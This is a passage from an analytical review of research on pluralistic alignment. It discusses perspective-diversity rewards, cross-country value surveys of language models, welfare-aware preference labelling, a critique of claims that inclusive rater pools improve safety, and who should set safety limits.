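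| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved both Qwen models on both tests. Even the 3-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.4 on the team's own test, but on OP-Bench GPT-5.4 came first and the small model fell well behind GPT-OSS-20B. The training data and the team's test came from the same source, so the trained models probably partly picked up the selection and wording of perspectives in that source.

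The reward for distinct perspectives was necessary. Without it, answers kept getting longer during training, which raised coverage without adding many new ideas. But when distinctness had the same weight as coverage, the match on questions with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their reference perspectives may favour the values of majority groups. The reward also does not penalise an unreasonable perspective, provided it differs from the others. A model asked why Australian women are so stupid could list the view that they are stupid among several better ones without lowering its reward. A developer would have to exclude such views separately.

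### Preferences that the answers don't reveal

Raters can reward only the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate answers produces only secular replies, the ratings will not show that some people prefer a faith-based reply.

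Researchers surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. People chose between answers written to express different values, such as traditional versus secular values, or survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, versus self-expression, which emphasises personal autonomy. 21 language models then answered the same everyday prompts. People varied widely within every country, but in English almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

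The 41% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, so their score on one contrast came from about seven choices, and fewer after the team excluded cases where people picked an ordinary Llama answer. The models' scores were averaged over about three times as many prompts. Scores based on fewer choices vary more by chance, so people would have looked more varied than models even if their underlying preferences had been equally varied. But chance variation can't explain why nearly all the models fell on the same side.

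Sampling more answers from the same models did little to increase the variety of values. Sets of four answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Making word choice more random didn't reliably add variety either. Asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. Models also learned each kind of value better from these sets than from answers by 21 different models, whether through prompting, SFT, DPO or GRPO. The team used this approach to collect the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment, the dataset against which Agarwal and colleagues compared their country models.

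Ali and colleagues took a similar precaution by generating answers under five different instructions. But the two instructions closest to a conservative view asked an uncensored model to answer as a Republican voter or as a believer in patriarchy. If the model mostly wrote caricatures, conservative raters had few thoughtful conservative answers to prefer. Their preference pairs would then look more like liberals' pairs, which could help explain why the trained models differed so little.

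### Whose feedback to collect

A developer with a limited budget also has to decide whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where a developer can pay for human labels on 20% of comparisons and uses a language model to predict the rest from descriptions of the people. The model predicts some people's preferences better than others', so human labels are more useful for the people whose preferences it predicts poorly.

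Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, estimates the value of each possible label as roughly

expected improvement × priority × (current quality + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Current quality measures how well the training labels so far represent a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. Priority lets the developer favour a chosen group. If ρ is 1, current quality doesn't affect a person's weight. If ρ is −5, a person with a quality of 0.75 gets about twice the weight of a person with 0.90. The method buys the most valuable label, updates that person's current quality and repeats.

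After DPO training, the method achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement in predicting people's preferences that human labels for every comparison would have brought. The best competing method achieved 50% to 59%.

Setting the priorities involved trade-offs in the data. Doubling the priority of a random tenth of the people raised the quality of their labels by 9 to 10 percentage points, but used more than a third of the budget on them and lowered quality for the worst-represented people. Changing ρ from 1 to −5 then recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-represented tenth. But decisions about whom to favour hardly affected the trained models, and mattered less than finding the comparisons that the model got wrong. In the two collections where the team varied these choices, no outcome changed by more than 0.13 points.

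The main limitation is that the "people" were synthetic characters, and their "human" labels were synthetic too. Thirteen real raters preferred the method's answers to those from random selection, but they judged what would suit a character, not themselves. The method also estimates errors by comparing the first model's predictions with those of three others. If all four make the same mistake about a group, the estimated error will be low and that group will get few human labels. The similarity that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found among 21 models makes this a serious risk.

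### The claim that inclusion improves safety

Ali and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their experiments. Instead of a trade-off between safety and inclusivity, they write, "inclusive approaches enhance safety outcomes". Their argument can be set out as five premises:

1. Groups differ in what they judge harmful.
2. Training on a group's ratings passes its judgments on to the model.
3. Keeping every rating reduces toxicity more than majority vote or unanimity does.
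4. Keeping every rating includes perspectives that those rules suppress.
5. A model with a lower toxicity score is safer.

The evidence supports the first premise well, though the differences are small. The evidence for the second and third is weaker, because chance differences between subsets of raters and unequal amounts of data could explain the results.

The fourth premise is the weakest because "inclusive" has two meanings in the argument: recruiting people from more groups, and keeping more of the ratings that people gave. The experiment on disagreement varied only the second. The same 1,095 people supplied the ratings under every rule, and majority vote discards a dissenting rating regardless of the rater's race or politics. It would suppress minority perspectives in particular if it discarded minority raters' judgments more often than other people's. The team could check this with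 its existing data but doesn't report doing so.

A direct test of inclusion would compare a mixed pool of raters with a single-group pool of the same size, but the team reports no such comparison. Its results suggest that mixing could make toxicity slightly worse. The gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings is 0.035, so if the effect of mixing is proportional, a model trained on an equal mix would score about 0.018 higher than one trained on women's ratings alone. Mixing may do better than this estimate because different people notice different harms. That benefit is plausible for a chatbot that discusses many subjects, but it is less likely to appear in a study where every prompt concerns gender.

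Taken at face value, the results on groups also imply that the pool of raters that produces the least toxic model is not the most representative one. A developer who cared only about the toxicity score would hire only women. One argument for a representative pool is that it would raise toxicity only slightly, since a difference of 0.018 is small compared with the reduction of 0.242 from training on everyone's ratings. Another is that people have a claim to influence a system they use, whether or not their influence lowers its toxicity score. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that inclusion improves safety.

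The toxicity score is also only loosely related to safety, since it doesn't measure polite stereotypes or dangerous instructions. The average score can fall even if the model still gives the answers that most offend a small group. Groups' average toxicity ratings were close, so the score is probably a fair guide to answers that nearly everyone finds rude, but it is poor for answers that groups rate differently, which are the ones a more inclusive pool of raters could change.

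The rule for combining judgments also affects whether inclusion improves safety. Suppose a developer blocks any answer that most members of at least one group find toxic. Adding a group can then lengthen the list of blocked answers but never shorten it, so inclusion reduces toxicity by design. But every group also loses answers that only another group objects to. If the developer instead uses an average or a majority vote, adding a more lenient group can increase toxicity.

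The experiments support the more modest claim that a developer can include a wider range of raters without making a model much more toxic. Ali and colleagues could test the stronger claim by training models on equally sized sets of ratings from women only, men only, and both, with several random draws of each. Women and men would then need to rate the models' answers.

### Safety limits set by experts or the public

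Even a pluralistic model needs limits. Sorensen and colleagues allow for safety restrictions on which answers count as reasonable, and suggest that developers may want to stop a model from adopting some perspectives, such as hateful ones. Whoever sets these limits decides how much disagreement the model can express, and Sorensen and colleagues note that such choices can be subjective or arbitrary.

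The case for experts is strongest when judging harm takes specialist knowledge. Most people can't tell, for example, whether instructions for making a poison would work. Experts may also notice more, which could be why the experts in the DICES study marked far more conversations unsafe than the crowd did. Fixed limits can also protect a small group from a majority that doesn't mind seeing it insulted.

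Experts are few and may resemble one another. Ali and colleagues cite Lazar and Nelson's argument that a demographic monoculture shapes AI safety and lacks legitimacy. Experts who mark more conversations unsafe aren't necessarily right, since a company's own experts may be cautious to protect its reputation. Ali and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge should serve democratic inclusion and not replace it.

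One way to combine expert and public judgment is to have experts estimate what an answer would lead to and have the public decide how much risk is acceptable. This works well for poisons, where the consequences are a matter of fact, but less well for toxicity, where much of the harm lies in how people experience an insult. The people an insult targets have relevant knowledge that a safety expert may lack, which is a reason to give their judgments special weight, whoever sets the final limit.

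The public could also set a minimum value that every group must get from an answer, and the choice of answer would then depend on that minimum. In the earlier example, a minimum of 0.4 would rule out answer A, which is worth only 0.3 to the minority. A minimum of 0.25 would allow both answers, and A would then win because it has the higher average.

Enforcing a minimum takes far more ratings per answer than most studies collect. If 30% of a group would find an answer toxic, the share in a sample of ten members could easily fall anywhere between 10% and 60%. In a sample of 100, it would usually fall between 21% and 39%. In the study by Ali and colleagues, each answer had an average of 0.4 Black raters.
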